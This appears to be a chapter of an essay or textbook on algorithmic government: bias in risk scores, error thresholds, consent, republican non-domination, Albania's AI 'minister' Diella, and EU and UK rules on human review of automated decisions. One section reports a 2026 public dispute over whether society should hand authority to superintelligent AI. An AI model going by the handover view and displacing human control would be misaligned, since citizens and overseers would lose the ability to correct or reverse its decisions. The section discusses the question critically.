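According to Danaher, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can be fairer as well as more accurate. An officer who picks travellers to search may be biased without knowing it. Zarsky says that replacing the officer's intuition with a program "protects minorities and other weaker groups". He suspects that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that prefers human profilers because the profilers' bias falls on other people.

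The suspicion about motives is hard to test, but the main claim has some support. Kleinberg and colleagues' model could have achieved its gains while reducing racial disparities. According to research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges in Virginia tended to give Black defendants longer sentences when they departed from a sentencing tool's advice.

One reply is that bias can enter through the data. American risk tools leave out race but usually include age, and Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones, so a penalty for youth falls more heavily on them. Danaher adds that bias can enter when people translate a task into code. Before a program can look for "people likely to commit crimes", somebody has to define that as something a computer can count, such as past arrests. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so the program may learn to send officers back to the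 same streets. Language models may also reproduce human failings. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared seven models with 35 human experts on disability assessments and reached the conclusion given in its title.

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these problems when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city's aims included avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and outperforming human caseworkers. The city found bias in tests and revised the model, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some bias remained in a live pilot, including against women. Lighthouse Reports called the model "both biased and ineffective", and the city dropped it. This counts against Zarsky's optimism, since few governments will take as much trouble as Amsterdam did. But the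 city could measure the model's bias and act on it, which is harder to do with a caseworker's hunches.

Automation may remove an official's prejudice, but designers still have to choose what "unbiased" means. If recorded reoffending is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model generally can't be right equally often about the people it flags in each group and also flag harmless people in each group at the same rate. Somebody has to decide which kind of unequal treatment to accept.

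### The two queens

Chomanski argues for delegation with a story about Queen Oona, who is trying someone for a serious crime. In one version, she weighs all the evidence carefully and explains her verdict clearly and truthfully. In the other, she is harsher when she is hungry, when her polo team has unexpectedly lost, or when the defendant is ugly, and she also wants to please the nobles and enrich her family. Chomanski thinks real judges are more like the second queen. There is plenty of evidence for this, including studies of asylum cases, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, in which judges who were assigned cases at random still reached very different results.

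Oona, the second queen, then gets advice from a sage who looks at the same evidence and announces whether the defendant is guilty, but never explains why. Trustworthy auditors find that Oona is more accurate with the sage's advice than without it, and that the sage alone would be more accurate still. So Oona starts deferring to the sage whenever the two disagree. Chomanski argues that people should welcome this, because they would welcome Oona becoming equally accurate through experience she couldn't put into words, and he sees no relevant difference between the two cases.

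The story shows that opacity isn't a decisive objection when the alternative is a queen who is hungry and wants to enrich her family. But Chomanski compares a real judge with an ideal machine. His auditors are trustworthy and know who was really guilty, whereas the bail researchers needed a special method just to learn which defendants would have missed court. A realistic sage might have learned from the queen's own past verdicts, or work for a company that wants its contract renewed. The fair comparison is between the officials a government has and the software it can buy, in the same kind of case, and in Dane County the judge did better on that comparison.

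### Why Danaher doubts resistance

Evgeny Morozov wants citizens to make a political issue of such systems and to sabotage them. Danaher takes resistance to mean blocking and dismantling algocratic systems, and he doubts people could do this across the whole of government. The devices that feed data to these systems are everywhere, and people need them for work and daily life. The devices are also so familiar that they are easy to overlook, and even people who know they are there may not realise what governments could do with the data.

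Danaher's more important doubt is whether resisting these systems would be right. An understaffed tax agency misses evasion that an algorithm could find, which leaves less money for public services. Smart electricity grids, which rely on the same techniques, help countries use renewable energy. And if Zarsky is even partly right, dismantling a system might let biased officials make decisions about minorities again. Danaher therefore prefers to look for ways to keep the systems while preserving participation.

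This is a good argument against resisting every algorithmic system, but most critics may not want to go that far. Amsterdam, for example, abandoned one model and continued to pay benefits. Citizens who oppose a particular system need only show that it is worse than what it would replace.

### What accuracy cannot settle

An accuracy figure shows how often a system predicts its target correctly, but somebody has to choose the target first. The bail model predicted which defendants would miss court, and a model that predicted violent crime would have selected different people for jail. Coglianese points out that software needs an objective stated in precise mathematical terms, and he hopes this will push legislatures to be clearer about what they want. If they stay vague, whoever writes the program will choose the objective.

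Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a benefit agency receives 10,000 claims, and a model estimates the chance that each claimant is ineligible. The estimates are calibrated, so 40% of the people it scores at 40% are ineligible. The agency refuses everyone at or above some threshold and pays the rest.

| Estimated chance of ineligibility | Claims | Ineligible | Eligible |
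|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 300 | 5,700 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 60% | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 |

Moving the threshold turns one kind of error into the other:

| Refuse at or above | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 1,460 | 1,500 |
| 60% | 280 | 1,100 | 1,380 |
| 40% | 880 | 700 | 1,580 |
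| 20% | 2,480 | 300 | 2,780 |

A 60% threshold is the most accurate, but it is the best choice only if the two errors are about equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone is five times as bad as wrongly paying someone, the agency should use 90%, even though it will make 120 more mistakes. If a wrongful payment is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should use 40%. In general, if a wrongful refusal is *r* times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should refuse a claim only when the chance of ineligibility is above *r*/(1 + *r*). The model can estimate that chance from data about claimants, but the agency cannot get *r* from such data, however much it has. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative, not empirical.

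In a 2024 preprint on the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how the choice between the judge and the score depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the judge was the better choice if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For new violent crime, the judge was better if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below those figures the data were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

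A better model would reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, so accuracy still matters a great deal. Officials also trade one error against the other, often without noticing, and a threshold at least makes the choice visible. But the people who set the threshold may not bear the consequences. Claimants suffer from wrongful refusals, and they may also suffer from wrongful payments because, as Afane and colleagues note, agencies often claw the money back later. Other people can't easily judge on claimants' behalf either. Research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them to guess correctly.

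## Consent, and freedom under algorithms that rule well

If nobody else can decide which errors a benefit claimant should risk, perhaps she can settle this herself by agreeing to let a model decide. People often hand over decisions this way, and a patient's consent is usually enough to justify surgery. It is less clear that consenting to a system of government counts as taking part in governing.

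### Permission, authorisation and withdrawal

A person's own consent is a kind of permission. A patient who signs a consent form can't complain that the surgeon operated without her permission, but she is unconscious during the operation and takes no part in it. She took part only in the decision to have it, and only because she could have refused. The same is true of a claimant who chooses automated assessment over an interview.

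Personal consent also binds only the person who gives it, which makes it a poor basis for governing millions of people. John Locke tried to solve this problem in the seventeenth century by arguing that anyone who lives in a country and uses its roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A taxpayer scored by an audit model is worse off than Hume's passenger, since she may not know that the model is scoring her.

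Authorisation by an elected body doesn't need everyone's agreement. When a parliament passes a law that lets an agency use a model for a stated purpose, the law binds the losing side too, because its members had a fair chance to win and will get another. Citizens take part through their representatives, so their participation is real if those representatives debated what the model was for. It is much weaker if a minister stretches an old law on computerised records to cover a system that nobody had in mind when the law was passed.

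People keep a part in governing if they can withdraw their consent. An agency that has to ask parliament to renew its permission every three years has to face its critics each time. But people can keep the right to withdraw consent after they have lost the ability. An agency that has dismissed its inspectors can't easily switch off the model that replaced them, and if Harari is right that states will depend less on their citizens, a government may see less reason to honour a withdrawal.

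### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced his Socialist Party to Diella, a "virtual minister" meant to fight corruption in public contracts. Diella started as a chatbot. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government later gave it ministerial rank.

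No Albanian had personally consented to this, and the voters had hardly authorised it either, since the Socialists won the election on 11 May, four months before Rama presented Diella. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*, the president's office said the decree gave the prime minister a specific function, on the winning party's proposal. The Albanian Government's list of ministers accordingly has no separate entry for Diella and makes Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning".

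Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of two decrees. They argued that the government had created a ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). But it found that the decrees were not general rules of the kind it could review, that the members had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, and that there was no actual office-holder whose appointment it could examine.

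The court published its full reasons a month later. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a tool for processing data in public tenders. It has no legal capacity, so the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

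This is somewhat reassuring, because officials can't blame Diella for a crooked contract if it has no powers. But the court reached that conclusion largely by finding nothing it could review, and the opposition never got a ruling on whether a government may have a virtual minister at all.

Diella doesn't seem to have governed much so far, and fourteen months after its appointment the government was still describing most of Diella's job as a plan. On 17 November 2026 Diella used a video message to introduce a new centralised procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) uses the future tense for the system's AI risk analysis. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. 24 Orë's *Rama* reports that Rama wants AI to run the whole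 procurement process eventually.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported in September that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation concerns people rather than the software, but a bidder who distrusts the agency has little reason to trust its program.

Albanians can still take back whatever authority Diella has, because they can vote Rama out and the next prime minister can drop the program. Elections are a valuable but imprecise check, since a voter who likes Rama's roads and dislikes his procurement software gets one vote for both. The check would also be weaker if the ministries lost the staff who know how to run a tender by hand.

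### Voting once

In a hypothetical country, after a long and honest debate, 60% of voters choose in a properly run referendum to hand all public decisions to a system with an excellent record. The terms rule out ever holding another referendum. These voters have taken part in a bigger decision than any Albanian voter has, but they take no part in public decisions afterwards.

John Stuart Mill discussed the individual version of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859), where he asked whether a man should be free to sell himself into slavery. He answered that we respect a man's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice gives up all future use of it. The referendum has the same flaw. Its result deserves respect because people are entitled to govern themselves, which is a strange reason to enforce a decision never to govern themselves again.

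A defender could reply that binding oneself is sometimes wise, and that a single panicked majority could end a revocable system. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks, and Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. But Ulysses expected his crew to untie him once the danger had passed, and the German clause protects later voters' ability to choose, which the referendum takes away.

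The referendum's authority would also fade. Fifty years later its youngest voters would be 68, and most of the population would be living under an arrangement nobody had asked them about. Values also change in that time. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967, and a system that perfectly enforced the wishes of the 1950 electorate would still be prosecuting it. The designers could have the system follow public opinion as it changes, but people often form their opinions by arguing about decisions that are theirs to make, and no such decisions would be left.

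### Deferring blindly

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has the most developed objection to arrangements like this, although algorithms aren't her subject. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she criticises proposals to improve democracy by having experts, or a small group of citizens chosen by lot, think on behalf of everyone else. In her view self-government requires that citizens be able to endorse the laws they live under as their own, at least on reflection. These shortcuts instead require what she calls blind deference, in which citizens must obey whatever the chosen group decides, even if they disagree with it and can't hold the group to account.

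Everyone defers to somebody, and few voters could assess a bridge design or a drug trial. Lafont objects to deference only when it is blind. Someone who relies on a representative but can question, replace or overrule her still has some control over what she does. By this test, the citizens of the referendum country defer blindly from the day after the vote, however well informed they were when they voted. Albanians do not yet defer blindly.

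Lafont also doubts that shortcuts achieve what their supporters expect. A policy usually needs people's cooperation, so if a government gets far ahead of its citizens' beliefs, they may evade the policy or reverse it. This is a good practical argument against rule by experts, but it is weaker against automation, because a government needs less cooperation when software enforces a rule by itself. The number-plate gate from the start of this subject, for example, works even on drivers who think it is absurd. The case against automated shortcuts therefore has to rest mostly on the claim about self-government.

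Alnemr's *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* extends Lafont's argument to software. Governments take the algocratic shortcut when they assume that algorithms are neutral and efficient and let them settle matters such as welfare and criminal justice without public deliberation, scrutiny or justification. Alnemr argues that this harms democracy by giving people's voice a smaller role in politics and reducing opportunities for civic engagement. She also warns that another shortcut would be a limited remedy, and looks to deliberation instead.

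Unlike in Lafont's other cases, citizens may defer to algorithms for years before they find out. People can see a proposal to hand power to experts and organise against it, but agencies often take the algocratic shortcut by buying a system, as Detroit's police did with facial recognition.

### Free, or only left alone

Suppose the system governs well and leaves people alone. On one common view they are then free, because freedom is non-interference, meaning that a person is free to the extent that nobody stops or punishes what they do. Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) instead define freedom as non-domination, which means not living under a power that one cannot check, even if that power never interferes.

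*Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (2018), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, uses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit to explain how someone can be unfree even when nobody interferes with him. A slave has a kind master and is happy to do what the master wants. Nobody whips, threatens or otherwise interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is obviously unfree, because the master could step in at any moment. In Danaher's terms, freedom has a modal condition, meaning that it depends on what would happen in nearby possible situations as well as on what does happen.

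Interference can also occur without domination. A tax interferes with people by taking their money whether they like it or not. Pettit would say it need not dominate them if they share control of the government that sets it and can contest how officials apply it.

Defenders of non-interference, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that their view can also explain why the slave is unfree. He isn't free to leave, or to refuse an order and go unpunished, and if we count all his options, he has few. That seems right for most real masters. The views then differ mainly over a master who would never interfere, whatever the slave did.

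Well-tested software might look like that master. Its behavior doesn't depend on mood, and engineers can check it in a huge range of cases. A claimant whose benefit has arrived correctly every month for ten years has good evidence that it will arrive next month, but that evidence is about the current version of the program. Somebody can change the program, perhaps overnight and for every claimant at once, and she can't judge from its past reliability what that person will do. If she and others can't find out about the change or resist it, a republican would call her unfree even during the ten good years.

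What the software does also matters. Danaher lists five ways governing algorithms can act on people's behaviour: recommending, nudging, manipulating, intervening and taking over. Some of these can make people freer. A recommendation can tell a widow about a pension she didn't know she could claim. A nudge makes one option easier and leaves the others open, as when an app reminds Danaher to go for a run. Manipulation may be worse than an open ban even if it blocks nothing, because it bypasses a person's judgment and leaves her nothing to object to.

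Intervention stops or penalises people, so it reduces somebody's freedom on either view, but it can also make others freer, as when a gate keeps cars out of a street where children play. Software that takes over a task can save people time but reduce their control. Danaher lets an autopilot do some of his driving, but he has to take over when it meets something it can't deal with. A tax agency that completes everyone's return saves them time, but also removes their chance to notice a mistake while filling it in. Republicans would ask whether people can refuse each of the five, or do something about whoever controls it.

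### Many small powers

Danaher adds to the republican argument the idea that small instances of domination can together threaten a person's freedom. He calls this "micro-domination", a term he borrows from Tom O'Shea, a philosopher who writes about disability. Someone who lives in a care home may depend on the staff's goodwill for when she gets up, uses the toilet and eats, and for whether she goes outside. Each of these is too minor to take to a court or tribunal, but together they give the staff control over most of her day. Danaher sets two conditions for micro-domination. Each instance must be a real case of domination, with some threat of intervention against anyone who doesn't comply, and the instances together must significantly threaten the person's freedom.

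Danaher thinks algorithms create the same pattern, and his evidence is an experiment by Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data, who tried to hide her pregnancy from the companies that collect marketing data. Vertesi wrote in 2014 that an average person's data was worth about 10 cents and a pregnant woman's about $1.50. She avoided credit cards for anything to do with the baby, asked relatives not to mention the pregnancy online, and unfriended an uncle who sent her a private message about it on Facebook. When her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair, a sign warned that the shop had to report excessive transactions to the authorities.

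Danaher concludes that the system tolerated Vertesi only while she behaved as it expected. He overstates this slightly when he writes that her behaviour was "flagged as potentially criminal", because the passage he quotes mentions a sign, not an actual report. The case still fits the theory, since domination consists in what others could do, whether or not they do it. But much of what Vertesi suffered was inconvenience, and Danaher admits that one case can't show how common the problem is.

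Suppose a government benefits app requires a claimant to log in by nine, upload a photograph of each job application, answer messages within a day and stay within the county, and it docks a few pounds for each lapse. No sensible person would go to a tribunal over a few pounds. The benefits office could therefore run her week without making a decision worth contesting, so a right to appeal each decision would give her very little protection. She needs some control over the rules that generate the decisions, or at least somebody who can challenge the deductions together.

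The idea of micro-domination could be too broad. A reader of Danaher's post commented that his 14-year-old son would feel micro-dominated by being told to brush his teeth. Danaher raises a similar worry, that people might become hypersensitive to small controls and lose the efficiency that algorithms bring, and says he has no answer yet. His first condition partly answers it, because a small demand isn't domination if the person can effectively contest it. For example, a bus timetable controls commuters' mornings, but they can vote against the council that sets it.

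### Whether only agents can dominate

One might object that algorithms can't dominate anyone because a master has to be a person, and that it is Facebook or a ministry that dominates people, using algorithms as tools. Danaher grants that this objection has some merit, but replies that tools determine how far a power reaches. A supervisor with a notebook, for example, could never check whether 200,000 claimants had logged in by nine.

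Danaher also cites the political theorists Hoye and Monaghan, who hold that big data systems can be "functionally agentless", meaning that their actions are difficult to trace to any person's instructions. If so, republicans would have to widen their idea of domination to include cases with no human master. Danaher is happy to do this but expects purists to be reluctant.

In most present cases, somebody could have changed or stopped the system that produced a result, even if nobody chose that result. Republicans care about this power to intervene. The claimant lives under the power of whoever can alter the program, even if no one there intended last month's deduction or could explain it. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, similarly holds that people's relations with bots have so far been relations with the people who design or deploy the bot, or who run the company, although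 he thinks generative AI may change this. Albania's judges reasoned in much the same way when they treated Diella as an instrument.

The referendum country is different, because nobody there can change or stop the system. A system that watches what people do and punishes those who disobey restricts them much as a master would, and gives them the same reasons to be careful around it. People who live below a volcano are in a hard situation but aren't dominated, because a volcano does neither of these things. It seems better to widen the concept of domination to include such systems than to say that people regain their freedom when the last human master loses control.

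### Power, procedure and authority

Lazar argues that governments and companies don't have to give up governing by algorithm, but that good ends alone don't justify it. They must also follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use this power. Stone and Mittelstadt draw on this distinction between ends, procedures and authority.

The three standards are separate. Suppose a contractor runs a city's housing list, and everyone agrees that the homes go to the people who need them most. The end is justified, but if applicants can't see or correct their files, the procedure is still bad, and they depend on the contractor continuing to behave well. Even if the contractor fixes that, it lacks authority if nobody gave it the job of deciding what counts as need, however well it decides.

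Lazar thinks that algorithms also make the standards harder to apply, because they change how power works. He distinguishes the means of governing, such as law or code, from its modality, which is how someone uses those means, for example by coercing, nudging or pre-empting people. Philosophers have often treated authority as the right to issue commands that others have a duty to obey. Software that pre-empts a choice gives no command that people could obey or disobey, so a theory of when people ought to obey doesn't cover when a government may remove the choice. Lazar also sees a difficulty with neutrality, the ideal of justifying power without taking sides on how people should live. Whoever programs a system to rank things has to decide what should come first, and that is hard to do neutrally.

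An instrumentalist will reply that procedures have drawbacks. If the housing contractor's unaccountable system places families a month sooner than an accountable one would, children spend an extra month in a hostel under the accountable system. Lazar's standards don't remove this drawback, but without them the families have no protection if the system gets worse.

### The dispute of November 2026

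Leaders of AI companies have recently argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more intelligent than any human. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, describes views inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep control. The reasoning, as Mills describes it, is that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

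Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An old company slide disclosed in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

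Rival executives had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

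Amodei replied to the Axios report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and argued that no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of legitimate government. He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, saying that even if a central ruler could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. In his view, the report had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, he thinks more autonomy is often desirable and will save lives, although some uses may need to slow down or stop. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without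 actually doing anything different in their products". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story.

None of the named executives defends government by AI, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. The public has heard the view attributed to Anthropic's staff only through anonymous sources, and so may not have heard its strongest version.

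Amodei's distinction is useful, but many public decisions fall on both sides of it. Deciding which district's ambulance calls to answer first is a task, like driving the ambulance, but whoever does it also governs the people waiting. Choosing tax returns for audit and scoring benefit claims are tasks of the same kind. A government could hand over most of its power one task at a time without ever deciding to let AI govern. "Human control" is just as vague until somebody says which decisions people would keep and how they would get the others back. Amodei's condition that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" doesn't settle everything either, because the referendum country used a democratic process to hand over power for good.

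## Human review and decisions reserved for people

The most common way to keep people in control is to have an official check the software's recommendations before they take effect. Governments like this approach because it needs no new institution. The agency keeps its software and staff and only adds an approval step. European law has encouraged similar checks since 1995.

### The law on decisions by software alone

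The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which Danaher quotes, gave everyone the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates things like their work, creditworthiness or conduct. People could contract out of the right, and governments could override it if they protected the person's "legitimate interests" in some other way. Danaher reads this as requiring human review of any automated system that could substantially affect someone's life. The word "solely" makes the rule narrower than that, because an agency could avoid it by having somebody look at the output. The directive didn't specify how carefully that person had to look.

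The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the word "solely" in Article 22. It allows fully automated decisions only when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises them and includes safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, since a parliament can use it to let a tax or benefits agency use software to make decisions. The person affected can still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

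An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one company compute a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this division of work in 2023. A German woman, OQ, could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

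The CJEU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The score itself counted as the decision, because banks drew so strongly on it that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, having decided nothing, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

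The court took its account of how banks behave from the German court that referred the case (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It didn't say how often a bank would have to depart from the score for the score to no longer count as the decision. But the ruling makes it legally important how officials usually respond to scores. If a housing office buys a risk score from a contractor and rejects nearly everyone who scores badly, the score may be the decision even though an official signs every letter. The ruling applies less clearly where one agency both computes the score and acts on it, because the court was worried about a gap that arises when different organisations do these things.

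The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of the software as well. Its rule on human oversight, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

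Article 14 requires that overseers be able to overrule the system, but it is much harder to regulate whether they will do so when they should. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can press a stop button to see if it works, but has no such simple test for whether a caseworker is aware of her own bias.

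### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them the month before, saying that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The sensitive uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency could therefore run a high-risk model for more than three and a half years from now without meeting Article 14.

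Until then Europeans depend mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would then no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, left the change out of an early draft. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to settle its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 22 October 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

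Britain loosened its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose replacement rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An EU agency must find an exception before letting software decide alone, while a British agency can usually go ahead if it tells people, lets them respond and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. The looser rules don't cover decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records, according to Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality*.

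The British law is clearer than the EU's in one respect, because it defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A token glance by a person therefore shouldn't take a decision outside the rules. But the definition depends on what "meaningful" means, and *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide from the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for further legislation defining it.

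### Danaher's two objections

Danaher calls human review a relatively mundane solution and doubts that it can work by itself. His first objection is that some systems are too opaque for a person to review. A legislature could require interpretable models, but this would be especially hard once opaque systems were dominant in a field.

This objection applies to reviewing the model's reasoning, but a reviewer can often check the result without understanding that reasoning. For example, a caseworker can notice that the software has confused two claimants with the same name and correct the error, or she can read the file and decide the case afresh. This works well when the decision depends on facts that somebody can look up, but much less well for predictions. If a model gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing court and the judge thinks it is more like 10%, nothing in the file will show which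 estimate is right, so Danaher's objection still largely holds.

Danaher's other objection is that systems that people can review would put experts in charge. Few citizens could examine a complicated model alone, and courts would also need specialists to explain it. Danaher doubts that citizens or courts would have the confidence to challenge those specialists. Relying on them would bring back Estlund's objection to epistocracy. Danaher also thinks data mining may widen the gap between those who control the data and everyone else.

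That seems too pessimistic about ordinary casework. A person reviewing a benefit claim needs to know benefits law and how to read a payslip, and many clerks do. Machine learning experts become powerful when the dispute is about the model itself, such as whether it treats two groups differently. But Danaher is right that review gives the public little part in decisions. It preserves the official's role, but the claimant keeps hers only if the official listens to her.

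### What reviewers do

The available figures suggest that officials rarely overrule the algorithms used in public services. In the 2010s, Polish job-centre clerks overrode their algorithm in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Poland dropped the system in 2019. In Catalonia, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that prison staff had departed from a program's assessment of prisoners' risk in 3.2% of cases. In 2022, the Eticas Foundation found that Spanish police kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases when assessing the danger to women who had reported violent partners.

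The scores may usually have been reasonable, but officials also have reasons to agree with them that have nothing to do with the case. An official who makes a mistake can blame the program if she followed the score, but will have to explain herself if she departed from it. *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025), a book about Swedish public administration, argues that employees often find it difficult or even impossible to reject an automatically generated proposal, and that this leaves little real difference between software that decides and software that only advises.

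Officials sometimes resist algorithmic recommendations. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that this changed their decisions at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits. In a 2019 paper, Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. The judges' real control over bail decisions therefore left some defendants worse off.

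The best evidence for reviewers comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County's program, which for a time showed some staff the wrong scores for families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared staff's decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the families, including what the caller had said, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

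In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues tried to isolate automation bias by having students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it missed the problem far more often than students working without one. Later results are more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people didn't follow an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype.

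More recent work mostly finds that people miss a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. All 44 had already been trained to use AI and evaluate its output critically. This weakens the case for relying on overseers' awareness of the problem, as Article 14 partly does.

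For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make simulated hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

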